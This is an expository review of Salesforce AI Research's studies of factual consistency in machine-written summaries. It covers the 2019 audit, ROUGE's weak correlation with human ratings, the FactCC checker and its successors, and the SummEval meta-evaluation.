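# Salesforce AI Research's work on factual consistency and the evaluation of summaries

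## What factual consistency means, and the 2019 audit that found errors in 30% of summaries

A text is factually consistent with a source document when it makes only claims that the document supports. Researchers also call this property faithfulness. From 2019 on, a group at Salesforce, an American business software company, studied whether machine-written summaries are factually consistent and whether the usual scores detect when they are not. The first paper in the series, *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, August 2019), audited the field's datasets, metrics and models. The group then built automatic checkers, including FactCC, compared metrics with human ratings in the SummEval study (with researchers at Yale), and eventually tested large language models as checkers.

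People read a summary to avoid reading the full document, so few of them will notice a mistake in it. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced FactCC in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, where they judged that the error rates of the time made automatic summaries "virtually useless in practice". The audience for these summaries has since grown. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, examined summary features that web browsers now offer to millions of people. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, report that Google's AI-written search answers reach more than 2 billion users.

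### Consistency and truth

In one example from the 2019 audit, the source article described how Brady Olson, a teacher at North Thurston High School in Washington State, tackled a 16-year-old student who had opened fire at the school. A summarization model wrote that Olson "opened fire on Monday morning". The teacher, the school and the shooting all come from the article, but the model attributed the shooting to the wrong person.

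The FactCC paper gives similar examples. A claim based on an article about Nyia Parler, the mother of a quadriplegic man, described her as "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler". Another article dated the video game Space Invaders to the late 1970s, but the summary dated it to 1970. Kryściński and colleagues noted that most such errors involve wrong names, numbers or pronouns, and that wrongly negated sentences are rarer.

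Their definition relies on entailment, where one text entails another if the second follows from the first. A summary is factually consistent if the source document entails every statement in it. Fact checking instead compares a claim with everything people know, to determine whether it is true regardless of what the source says. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a bridge has collapsed, a summary that repeats the error is factually consistent even though it is false. Correcting the error would make the summary true but inconsistent with its source.

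The second combination occurs in real data. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a Google study, discusses an article about a London mayoral contest. The article never mentions the year, but one system added "2016". The year was correct, but it is still a hallucination by the strict definition, which is content in generated text that the source does not support. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, as in the Olson sentence, from extrinsic ones, which bring in material from elsewhere.

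Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues would accept one if it makes the summary better, but Salesforce's definition does not allow it. The choice made little practical difference for the systems of 2020, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the Google study were also false. In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) relied on that finding when they counted every unsupported statement as an inconsistency, accurate or not.

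The strict rule is harder on good human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent language models on five datasets. When the researchers checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average on one dataset, a science news collection whose task invites writers to explain technical terms. The human scores recovered when they checked the same claims against outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues argue that people more often add background on purpose while models more often make it up, and a check against the source alone cannot distinguish the two.

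### News summaries and the ROUGE score

The Olson error is typical of abstractive summarization, in which a system writes new sentences. An extractive system copies sentences from the source, so it is unlikely to attribute one person's actions to another, though it can still mislead by leaving out context. Some systems combine the two methods by selecting passages and then rewriting them.

Most of the systems the audit covered were trained on CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news articles. Each article comes with a few highlights written by its own authors, and researchers use these as the reference summary, the human-written text they compare with a machine's output. Other researchers originally built the collection as a fill-in-the-blank reading test. About 11,700 of the articles are reserved for testing.

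The comparison usually relied on ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with its reference. Lin (2004) introduced these scores in *ROUGE*. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

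*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a 2021 survey by Huang, Feng and colleagues, illustrates this weakness with an example. The reference is "I am having vacation in Hawaii", and the summary is the same sentence with "not" after "am". The summary contradicts the reference but contains all six of its words and four of its five word pairs, so its recall, the share of the reference that it recovers, is 100% on ROUGE-1 and 80% on ROUGE-2. The calculation also doesn't use the source article, so a summary can contradict the article and still score almost as well, as long as its wording stays close to the highlights.

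### What the audit found

To see how often this happened, Kryściński and colleagues drew articles at random, paired each with a summary from a randomly chosen abstractive model, and read 200 pairs themselves. They looked only for factual errors, not clumsy language. Sixty of the summaries, or 30%, had consistency problems. A reader could explain away some of the errors, but they thought many were serious enough to have severe repercussions if a publisher released the summaries unedited.

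A separate study tested ROUGE against human ratings. The researchers collected summaries of 100 articles from 13 systems, ten abstractive and three extractive. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each summary for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence, and the researchers averaged their ratings. They then computed the Pearson correlation between these averages and the ROUGE scores. This correlation runs from -1 to 1, and a value near zero means the two measures have little or no linear relationship. Across all 13 systems, it never rose above 0.08 for any of the four qualities or any version of ROUGE.

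The low correlation may be partly due to noisy ratings rather than ROUGE itself, since noise pulls even a good metric's correlation toward zero. Untrained judges agree poorly about consistency. When the Salesforce group later tried to collect consistency labels from crowd workers for FactCC, agreement was too low for the labels to be useful. The group cited earlier work in which agreement became satisfactory only with 12 judgments per item, while the audit had five.

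The researchers suspected noise too, so they also compared rankings of the systems using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two rankings order the same items on a scale from -1 to 1. For example, if human judges rank four systems A, B, C, D from best to worst and ROUGE ranks them B, A, D, C, the rankings agree on four of the six possible pairs and disagree on two, A with B and C with D. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (4 - 2) / 6, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0.

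For consistency, with one reference summary per article, the three versions of ROUGE gave these results:

| Systems | Pearson correlation of scores | Kendall's tau of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| 10 abstractive | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| 3 extractive | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.48 to 0.49 |

So rankings help somewhat. A tau of 0.28 means that, ties aside, ROUGE and the judges put about 64 of every 100 pairs of systems in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. That is a weak basis for declaring one system better than another. The higher figure for extractive systems is weak evidence because it comes from only three of them.

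The researchers found no improvement when they collected more human reference summaries, which give a system credit for other good wordings. With five references per article, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and consistency fell from 0.08 to 0.02, and tau barely changed.

People also disagree about what belongs in a summary. In another experiment, five workers each summarized the same 100 articles, which averaged between 16 and 17 sentences, and marked the sentences they had drawn on. On average, three or more workers marked the same sentence only 0.63 times per article. The figure rose to 1.39 when the workers had three questions that their summary must answer. A single reference summary is therefore one person's selection among many defensible ones, and overlap with it partly measures whether a system made the same selection.

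Some references were not proper summaries. Simple pattern searches found links to other stories, placeholder text and stray web code in 0.47% of CNN/DailyMail's training examples, 5.92% of its validation examples and 4.19% of its test examples. One set of highlights about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with an invitation to read about his team's Christmas party. In Newsroom, another large news collection, the share was a little over 3% in all three sets. These shares are small, but in CNN/DailyMail they were highest in the validation and test sets, which researchers used to measure progress.

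There was also little progress to measure. News writers put the important facts first, and in CNN/DailyMail nearly 60% of the content that human readers marked as important was in the first third of the article. Simply copying the first three sentences scored 40.24 on ROUGE-1. The best of the 13 systems scored 41.59, and five of the ten abstractive systems scored lower than copying did. Copying almost never misstates the source, yet it scored about the same on ROUGE as a group of models that, by the researchers' own reading, misstated it in about three out of ten summaries.

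### How far the 30% figure reaches

Sixty errors in 200 summaries are ample proof that the problem existed, and the correlations show that ROUGE was not a useful way to find it. The 30% rate is approximate. Even if the 200 summaries were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 37%. The authors checked the summaries themselves and published no measure of how often independent readers would have agreed with them, which matters because some readers might have excused some of the errors.

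Later papers applied the 30% figure more broadly. The FactCC paper reported errors in "up to 30%" of summaries from abstractive models, citing the audit and three other studies. Huang and colleagues repeated that wording in their survey and credited the FactCC paper, although the figure came from earlier work. The rate depends heavily on the data and can be much higher than 30%. Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset, and the annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. XSum's reference summaries are the opening sentences that journalists wrote for their articles. These often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, so models trained on them learn to add information that isn't in the source text.

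The 30% figure also depends on the models tested, and those of 2019 are long obsolete. More recent figures count different things. Xia and colleagues used a language model to check 41,331 browser summaries of news articles sentence by sentence. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor refuted the remaining 14.7%. Most of the faults they examined closely were loose wording or added context, and outright invention was rare. Xu and colleagues split Google's search answers into 98,020 single claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them.

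Neither result is directly comparable to the 30%, which is a share of whole summaries. If a summary has ten sentences and each has an independent 2.5% chance of contradicting the source, about 22% of summaries will contain at least one contradiction. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that number, but the example shows why 2.5% can't be taken as a twelvefold improvement. Models also haven't caught up with people in every comparison, since the human judges Liu and colleagues recruited rated human-written summaries as more faithful than those of all five models.

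### Scoring a checker

Comparing summaries with their sources by hand is slow, so the next step was a checker, an automatic method for judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. Checkers also have to be evaluated, and plain accuracy is a poor measure when errors are uncommon. If 90 of 100 summaries are consistent, a checker that labels all of them "consistent" is 90% accurate but finds no errors.

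Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. The checker that always outputs "consistent" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A second checker that passes 81 of the 90 consistent summaries and catches 6 of the 10 inconsistent ones has a plain accuracy of 87%, lower than that of the useless checker. But the second checker's balanced accuracy is higher, at 75%, the average of 90% and 60%.

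The correction matters because the share of consistent examples varies widely between test sets. It ranged from 6.6% to 90.6% across the six sets that Laban and colleagues brought together in 2021. A checker could reach 90.6% plain accuracy on the most consistent set by approving everything, or 93.4% on the least consistent by rejecting everything. In FactCC's test set, 85% of the examples were consistent.

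## Automatic checkers: FactCC, QAFactEval and what retesting showed

In 2019, no one had a set of summaries labeled for factual consistency for training a checker, and labeling one by hand would have been slow and expensive. Kryściński and colleagues instead wrote a program that automatically turns news articles into labeled examples. They released FactCC, the checker trained on these examples, in October 2019 and published the final paper in November 2020 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

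### How FactCC learns from artificial errors

The program picks a random sentence from a CNN/DailyMail article. The article supports its own sentence, so the program labels the pair "consistent". It then paraphrases the sentence by back-translation, using Google's translation service to turn it into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and then back into English. The wording changes slightly but the meaning should stay the same, so the program labels this version "consistent" too.

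To make inconsistent examples, the program alters both versions. It can replace a name with another from the article, replace a number or date, change a pronoun, or add or remove "not". It also duplicates or deletes random words in some examples so that the checker learns to ignore such slips, which summarization models make too.

"Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta", shortened from one of the paper's examples, is a consistent sentence. Back-translation might turn it into "Snow was forecast for Atlanta later in the weekend", which is also consistent. Negation gives "Snow wasn't predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta", which is inconsistent. If the article also mentions Boston, a name swap could give "Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Boston". The program would label this inconsistent without checking whether the article predicted snow there too. Random noise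 could repeat a word, as in "Snow was was predicted", without changing the label.

Some swaps are crude because the program treats people, places and institutions as one pool of names. In another of the paper's examples, it changed "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" to "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

The program produced 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them inconsistent. The researchers used them to fine-tune, or further train, BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google. The resulting model, FactCC, takes a whole article and one summary sentence and classifies the sentence as consistent or inconsistent. The researchers used the whole article because a summary sentence can combine facts from several places, and because understanding a "he" or "it" in the source may require earlier sentences.

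The program also records where each sentence came from and which words it changed. A second version of FactCC, called FactCCX, learns from these records to highlight the relevant passage in the article and the suspect words in the summary. In one test article, publicist Angela Moore said the musician B.B. King was back home with his grandchildren. The summary said Moore "was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren". FactCCX correctly classified this claim as inconsistent and highlighted passages in both texts.

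### The first results

For the test set, the researchers labeled 503 sentences from summaries that ten models had generated. They compared FactCC with two other versions of BERT that they had trained, one on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labeled for entailment, and the other on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In the 2019 version of the paper, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74.15% and FactCCX 72.88%, compared with 51.51% for the MNLI model and 52.07% for the FEVER model.

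In the published version, Kryściński and colleagues report slightly different scores of 72.65% for FactCC and 51.39% for the MNLI model, with the other two unchanged. In the project's code repository, they note that they fixed some misaligned hand-labeled examples and recomputed the scores, which may explain the change. FactCCX now scores slightly higher than FactCC, but such a small gap means little because half of the balanced accuracy depends on the inconsistent sentences, which were only a small minority of the 503.

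The published paper added a test on XSum, the BBC dataset with heavily reworded one-sentence summaries. FactCC scored 54.11%, below the MNLI model's 59.92%. The researchers had expected this because their program never creates a claim that merges several source sentences.

They also ran an existing ranking test, in which each item pairs one article sentence with a correct claim and an incorrect one. A checker fails an item if it gives the incorrect claim the higher probability of being correct. FactCC failed 30.0% of the items, compared with 32.4% for the best earlier model and 32.1% for the researchers' own MNLI model. The MNLI model had done barely better than guessing with whole articles, but it came within about two points of FactCC when the source was a single sentence.

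Finally, the researchers tested whether FactCCX's highlights helped people. Three crowd workers judged each of 100 claims. The highlights cut the average time per task from 225 to 178 seconds, and inter-annotator agreement rose from 0.157 to 0.253 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The paper describes this rise as 38%, but measured from the starting value it is 61%. Agreement was still low with the highlights. The experiment measured speed and agreement but not accuracy, and highlights can raise agreement by steering everyone toward the same wrong answer.

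### How artificial errors differ from real ones

The researchers found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that violated common sense. People spot such errors easily, but it is hard to write a rule that produces them. FactCC also missed errors in the order of events and pronouns that referred to the wrong person. Readers can spot some of these errors only by considering several summary sentences together, but FactCC checks each sentence separately.

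*A Close Examination of Factual Correctness Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, a Stanford course project by Zhang, found that FactCCX scored 97.42% on new artificial examples, compared with the 72.88% it had scored on real summaries. Zhang then applied the same error-making rules to human-written reference summaries instead of article sentences. Balanced accuracy was 73.22% on CNN/DailyMail and 66.43% on XSum, so a change of wording was enough to cause a large drop even with familiar kinds of error. The XSum result is less reliable because Zhang treated the unaltered references as consistent but found unsupported facts in about 30% of a sample of them.

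On the real summaries, accuracy was above 90% for claims that shared most of their wording with the article and about 70% for those that shared little. Zhang concluded that FactCCX finds the most similar sentence in the article and compares it with the claim word by word. The model can also process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the article and claim together. CNN/DailyMail articles average 664 words, so FactCCX doesn't process the end of many of them.

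In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared the artificial errors with real ones. In CNN/DailyMail summaries, most real errors came from shortening or merging sentences. For example, one summary said that two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there. In XSum summaries, 60% of the errors added information from outside the article. FactCC's program takes its replacement names and numbers from the article itself, so it rarely produces errors like these.

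Goyal and Durrett then trained three checkers on FactCC-style examples. All three scored above 90% on new artificial examples, but only 72% to 77% on real CNN/DailyMail summaries and 51% to 54% on XSum. Training on artificial errors from a paraphrasing model instead of fixed rules worked no better on XSum. Training on 2,000 human-labeled XSum summaries raised the best score there to 78.7%. That checker classified each grammatical link between two words separately, and the human labels marked which words were wrong. The improvement did not carry over to CNN/DailyMail, where the best checker trained on these labels scored only 55.9%.

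The artificial errors used to train FactCC are also less like the errors newer summarization models make. For *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov asked trained crowd workers to classify the errors in 2,250 summaries. The workers found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The most common errors in the CNN/DailyMail summaries were wrong names or participants, which FactCC's swaps imitate, and unclear or wrong references to something mentioned earlier, which the swaps mostly don't cover. The newer models in the study made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors involved links between sentences.

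### Entailment models applied sentence by sentence

FactCC initially outperformed entailment models, which classify whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Laban and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and Microsoft, suspected that the entailment models had done badly because they had been trained mostly on pairs of single sentences but were being given whole articles.

In one of their examples, the article doesn't support the last sentence of a three-sentence summary. An entailment model given both full texts put the probability that the summary follows from the article at 0.91. SummaC, the method Laban and colleagues developed, compares every summary sentence with every article sentence and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. The scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67, and the low third score identifies the unsupported sentence.

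The researchers tested this on a benchmark, also called SummaC, that they had assembled from six test sets, including FactCC's. Average balanced accuracy across the six was 72.1% for the simple method, 74.4% for a trained version called SummaC-Conv, and 62.8% for FactCC.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the same entailment model and changed only how they divided the texts. For a model trained on MNLI alone, comparing pairs of sentences instead of full texts raised the average from 56.4% to 70.3%. For a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset of nearly identical passages that differ in whether they support a claim, the average was 72.1% either way. Splitting the text therefore helped most when training had not prepared the model for long documents, and better training data could have much the same effect.

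### Checking a summary by asking questions

Other checkers turn a summary into questions and compare the answers with the source. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) found that these checkers' performance depended heavily on how they generated questions. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a Salesforce study, therefore tested each part of the process separately and combined the best parts into a new checker.

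They illustrate the method with a source that reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks." QAFactEval works in four steps:

1. It selects a phrase from the summary as an expected answer, here "the Bucks".
2. It generates a question with that answer, "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. It answers the question from the source, which gives "the Rockets".
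4. It compares the two answers. They match poorly, so the score is only 0.20.

The checker repeats this for the other phrases it selects and averages the scores. If it can't answer a question from the source, that question scores zero. It also discards any question it can't answer from the summary, since the question is probably faulty. In the same example, a sentence-by-sentence entailment model gives a support score of just 0.08, so both methods catch the error.

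The checker's balanced accuracy on the validation data was 77.5% when it asked about all short noun phrases. Asking only about names produced about three questions per summary and lowered accuracy to 66.4%. Requiring the two answers to match exactly lowered accuracy to 68.4%, because a correct answer can use different words. Changing the model that answered the questions made little difference.

The best question generator often wrote awkward questions. For a summary about the former footballer Paul Merson, it produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" A more fluent generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" The extra words in the awkward question gave the answering model more context, and it returned the expected answer, "Townsend's call-up", for a perfect match. Its answer to the fluent question was different and scored 0.30.

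On the six SummaC datasets, QAFactEval averaged 77.8%, QuestEval, an earlier question-based checker, 68.2%, and FactCC 70.4%. A sentence-by-sentence entailment model trained on MNLI averaged 75.7%. Fabbri and colleagues then combined question-based and entailment scores, which raised the average to 78.3% with artificial training data and 79.5% when they tuned the combination on human labels from each dataset. XSum remained difficult, with QAFactEval scoring 63.1% and the tuned combination 60.9%.

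These averages are not directly comparable with those of Laban and colleagues. FactCC's average was 7.6 points higher in the later study, partly because Fabbri and colleagues had relabeled one of the datasets. They judged that many summaries marked as inconsistent in that dataset had only left out important content or included unimportant content.

### Why FactCC lost its lead

The FactCC test set appears in all three studies, so it shows how the comparison changed:

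| Study | Checker | Source text per comparison | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues | BERT trained on MNLI | Whole article | 51.39% |
| Kryściński and colleagues | FactCC | Whole article | 72.65% |
| Laban and colleagues | RoBERTa trained on MNLI | Whole article | 61.3% |
| Laban and colleagues | FactCC | Whole article | 75.9% |
| Laban and colleagues | SummaC, simple version | One sentence | 83.8% |
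| Fabbri and colleagues | RoBERTa trained on MNLI | One sentence | 89.8% |
| Fabbri and colleagues | FactCC | Whole article | 77.1% |

FactCC scored 21 points higher than the MNLI model in the original study, but almost 13 points lower than an MNLI model on FactCC's own test data in the QAFactEval study. Much of the early advantage therefore came from how the researchers had applied the competing model.

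The later studies also used RoBERTa, an improved successor to BERT, and the entailment model in the last study was a large version with 355 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the original FactCC. They used labeled validation data to tune each checker's threshold, the score above which a summary counts as consistent. These changes probably explain some of the rise from 51.39% to 61.3%, since the models with those two scores both used whole articles.

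Model size doesn't fully explain the reversal. Laban and colleagues also tested an entailment model about the size of the original BERT, trained only on MNLI. It averaged 69.5% across the six datasets when applied sentence by sentence, well above FactCC's 62.8%.

The original argument for checking claims against the whole article still partly holds. Summaries in the CNN/DailyMail style stay close to the source, so one article sentence is often enough to check a claim. XSum summaries combine more information, and the sentence-by-sentence MNLI model scored only 61.5% on them in the QAFactEval study.

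### Reusing the artificial data, and small checkers since then

FactCC's artificial examples remained in use after other checkers had overtaken it. Laban and colleagues trained SummaC-Conv on 10,000 of them, and Fabbri and colleagues trained their combined checker on 50,000. The underlying models in both checkers had already learned entailment or question answering from other data. The artificial examples only taught the checkers how to weigh those models' scores, so it mattered less that the errors were crude.

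The combined checker scored higher on FactCC's test set after training on artificial examples (91.1%) than after tuning on human labels (89.3%), even though the version tuned on human labels was better on average across all six datasets. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this is because the artificial errors were meant to resemble the ones in that test set.

Later researchers still used artificial training data but had language models write it. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (Agarwal, 2024) describes how this works in MiniCheck, a small checker from 2024. GPT-4 writes pairs of sentences that support a fact only when taken together, then builds a document around them. Leaving out part of a pair gives a document that doesn't support the fact. This teaches the checker to combine information from several sentences, which FactCC's rules could not do. Agarwal instead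 trained small models on existing, mostly human-labeled datasets and reported better overall results than MiniCheck across 22 test datasets.

Small checkers and both approaches to training data remain in use. *GauntletScore* (2026) lists models fine-tuned on artificial claims, such as MiniCheck and its successors, among the main types of automatic checker. On an October 2026 leaderboard that the paper cites, the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, still had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing supplied documents.

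Some recent checkers also give reasons for their verdicts, as FactCCX was meant to do with its highlights. *InFi-Check* (2026) uses training data that language models generate without human effort, and links each sentence of a claim to the source sentences that support it. Experts reviewed a sample of 100 examples for quality. *ThinknCheck* (2026) fine-tunes a compact model to write a short chain of reasoning before answering yes or no.

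Entailment models have also remained competitive on modest hardware. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) built a checker called HallDetect in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. A language model splits an answer into single claims, and an entailment model with 435 million parameters compares each claim with pieces of the source. The pieces range from the whole document down to a sixteenth of it, so the method doesn't depend on choosing one length in advance. If the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it, HallDetect flags the entire answer.

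HallDetect beat other methods that use similar computing power on three of four datasets. The researchers did not compare it with MiniCheck, which they consider its closest competitor, or with full-size commercial models. They also chose not to test on FactCC because its artificial errors don't fully resemble those of language models. That objection applies only to the million training examples. The 503 test sentences came from real summarization models, though those models were long out of date by 2026.

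## Human ratings as the test of metrics: the SummEval study

ROUGE and most other summary metrics produce a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, so researchers test them by comparing their scores with human ratings. The 2019 audit used crowd workers' ratings, which may have been too noisy for a fair test. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues from Yale and Salesforce collected ratings from both crowd workers and experts, and used the expert ratings to re-evaluate 14 metrics. They released the study in July 2020 and published the final version in 2021 in TACL, a computational linguistics journal.

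### How the ratings were collected

The researchers picked 100 CNN/DailyMail test articles at random and gathered summaries of each from 16 systems. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- Coherence: whether the sentences build into an organized whole.
- Consistency: whether the summary is factually consistent with its source.
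- Fluency: whether the individual sentences are well written.
- Relevance: whether the summary selects the important content.

Eight judges rated each of 1,600 summaries, which gives 12,800 summary-level annotations. However, the published correlations seem to cover 17 systems rather than 16. The final results table lists 17, and *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) counts 1,700 expert-rated summaries. The highest Kendall's tau for consistency, 0.7059, also fits 17 systems, which make 136 pairs, because it equals 96/136. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, and without ties tau would have to be a whole number divided by 120, which cannot give 0.7059.

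The researchers also released 44 sets of summaries from 23 papers and a software toolkit that runs the metrics through a common interface. Before then, papers often compared their systems with only a few others and used their own rating procedures.

### Experts and crowd workers

Inter-annotator agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and only 0.41 among the experts, all of whom had written about summarization. The experts then reviewed any of their scores that differed from another expert's by more than two points, and their agreement rose to 0.71.

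During this review the experts could see one another's first-round scores, so an expert might have moved toward the others without being persuaded. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged this risk and replied that they had encouraged the experts to remain critical and discuss contested examples. That may have improved the ratings, but the only measure of independent agreement among the experts is still the 0.41 from the first round, not the later 0.71.

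Agreement alone doesn't show which group was right. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated, and the experts' ratings look more accurate in the paper's examples. The paper shows three summaries of an article about a Queen's Guard soldier who slipped on a manhole cover. One said that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the crowd gave it 3.4. Another was factually correct but contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd gave it 3.2 for consistency, less than the summary with the error, apparently because they treated the repetition as a factual problem.

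*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes a similar experience among researchers who studied dialogue summaries. Five crowd workers rated 14 models, and the models' average consistency scores ranged from 3.21 to 3.40. The researchers considered this narrow range unrealistic and turned to student annotators. Later studies that use SummEval often drop its crowd ratings, as Son, Park and colleagues (2022) do in *HaRiM+*.

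### Which metrics matched the experts

Fabbri and colleagues ranked the systems by their average score on each metric and by their average expert rating, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Each article had 11 reference summaries, the original and ten from the 2019 audit. The table shows some of the metrics, along with two simple measures of copying:

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
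|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BertScore-r | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BertScore-f | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Extractive density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Novel three-word sequences | 0.03 | -0.57 | -0.35 | -0.13 |

ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word sequences, put 116 of the 136 pairs of systems in the same order as the experts. ROUGE-L did so for 78, not far above the 68 expected by chance.

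BertScore uses the language model BERT to match words with similar meanings. Its recall version (BertScore-r) measures how much of the reference the summary covers, its precision version measures how much of the summary matches the reference, and BertScore-f combines the two. Precision had a tau of -0.19 with consistency, so BertScore-f lost most of recall's advantage. Length probably explains part of the gap between recall and precision. Longer summaries cover more of the reference but also contain more that isn't in it, and length alone had a tau of 0.43 with consistency. The extractive systems wrote about 79 to 100 words on average, compared with about 60 for T5 and BART, two of the best abstractive models.

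Extractive density measures how long the copied passages in a summary are. It is the average, over all the words in the summary, of the length of the copied run each word belongs to, with new words counted as zero. If a ten-word summary has one copied run of eight words and two new words, its density is (8 × 8) / 10 = 6.4. This calculation doesn't check any facts, yet it predicted consistency better than most of the metrics did. A copied sentence rarely misstates its source, and most of the systems copied heavily. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this is also why metrics based on longer word sequences did well.

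The link is weaker among systems that copy less. T5 and an older system called Bottom-Up had similar densities, 13.0 and 12.6, but the experts gave T5 4.93 for consistency and Bottom-Up 4.25. A model that accurately rewrites everything would have a low density, and a copied sentence with one wrong name would still have a fairly high one.

Later tests confirmed this weakness. Dai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ernst and others in which metrics that correlated well with SummEval's consistency ratings failed to detect summaries where every person's name had been swapped for another from the source. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022), Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto found evidence that metrics that don't need a reference summary may rely on word overlap, length and how predictable the text is, and that they often misranked the best abstractive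 systems of the time.

### Why the 2019 correlations were so much lower

The 2019 audit found a Pearson correlation of at most 0.08 between ROUGE and consistency, while SummEval reports a tau of 0.53 for ROUGE-1. The audit used crowd ratings and correlated the scores of individual summaries, whereas SummEval used expert ratings and compared whole systems.

The second difference matters more. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports ROUGE-1's correlation with SummEval's consistency ratings, using Spearman's coefficient, which compares rank orders. The correlation was 0.137 across all the individual summaries but 0.744 across system averages. Averaging over 100 articles removes much of the noise in single scores, and telling a good system from a bad one is easier than telling which of two summaries contains an error.

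*Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.175 between ROUGE-1 and the expert consistency ratings of individual summaries. That is higher than the 2019 figures. Better ratings may have contributed slightly to the increase, but the systems and references also differed. The correlation is still low, so ROUGE remains a poor way to find inconsistent summaries, even if it can help rank systems that differ greatly in quality.

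Even the system rankings are uncertain because there are so few systems and articles. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) calculated a 95% confidence interval of -0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's system-level correlation on SummEval, a range that includes both no relationship and a strong one. They also found that ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgments was near zero for systems about half a point apart on ROUGE-1, the average improvement that recent papers had reported on CNN/DailyMail.

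### Scores near the ceiling

More than two-thirds of the systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency. BanditSum, an extractive system, scored 4.99, and copying the first three sentences scored 4.98. Each average comes from 300 scores (three experts rating 100 summaries), so one expert lowering one score from 5 to 2 could close the 0.01 gap. Kendall's tau nevertheless gives this pair the same weight as BanditSum paired with the weakest system, which scored 3.27.

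The original reference summaries averaged 4.47, lower than the summaries from most of the systems. Many contained links or teasers for other stories, which the experts treated as hallucinations because they weren't in the article. One reference about the footballer Radamel Falcao, which ended by inviting readers to click for more Manchester United news, scored 2.0. If a metric is based on similarity to these references, a system can therefore score higher by reproducing their faults.

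### RoSE and smaller units of judgment

Some of the same researchers later tried to make human evaluation more reliable. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) introduced RoSE, a benchmark from Yale, Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon. The researchers split each reference summary into atomic content units, short statements that each contain one fact. Crowd workers then marked which units appeared in a machine summary, and the summary's score was the share of units they found.

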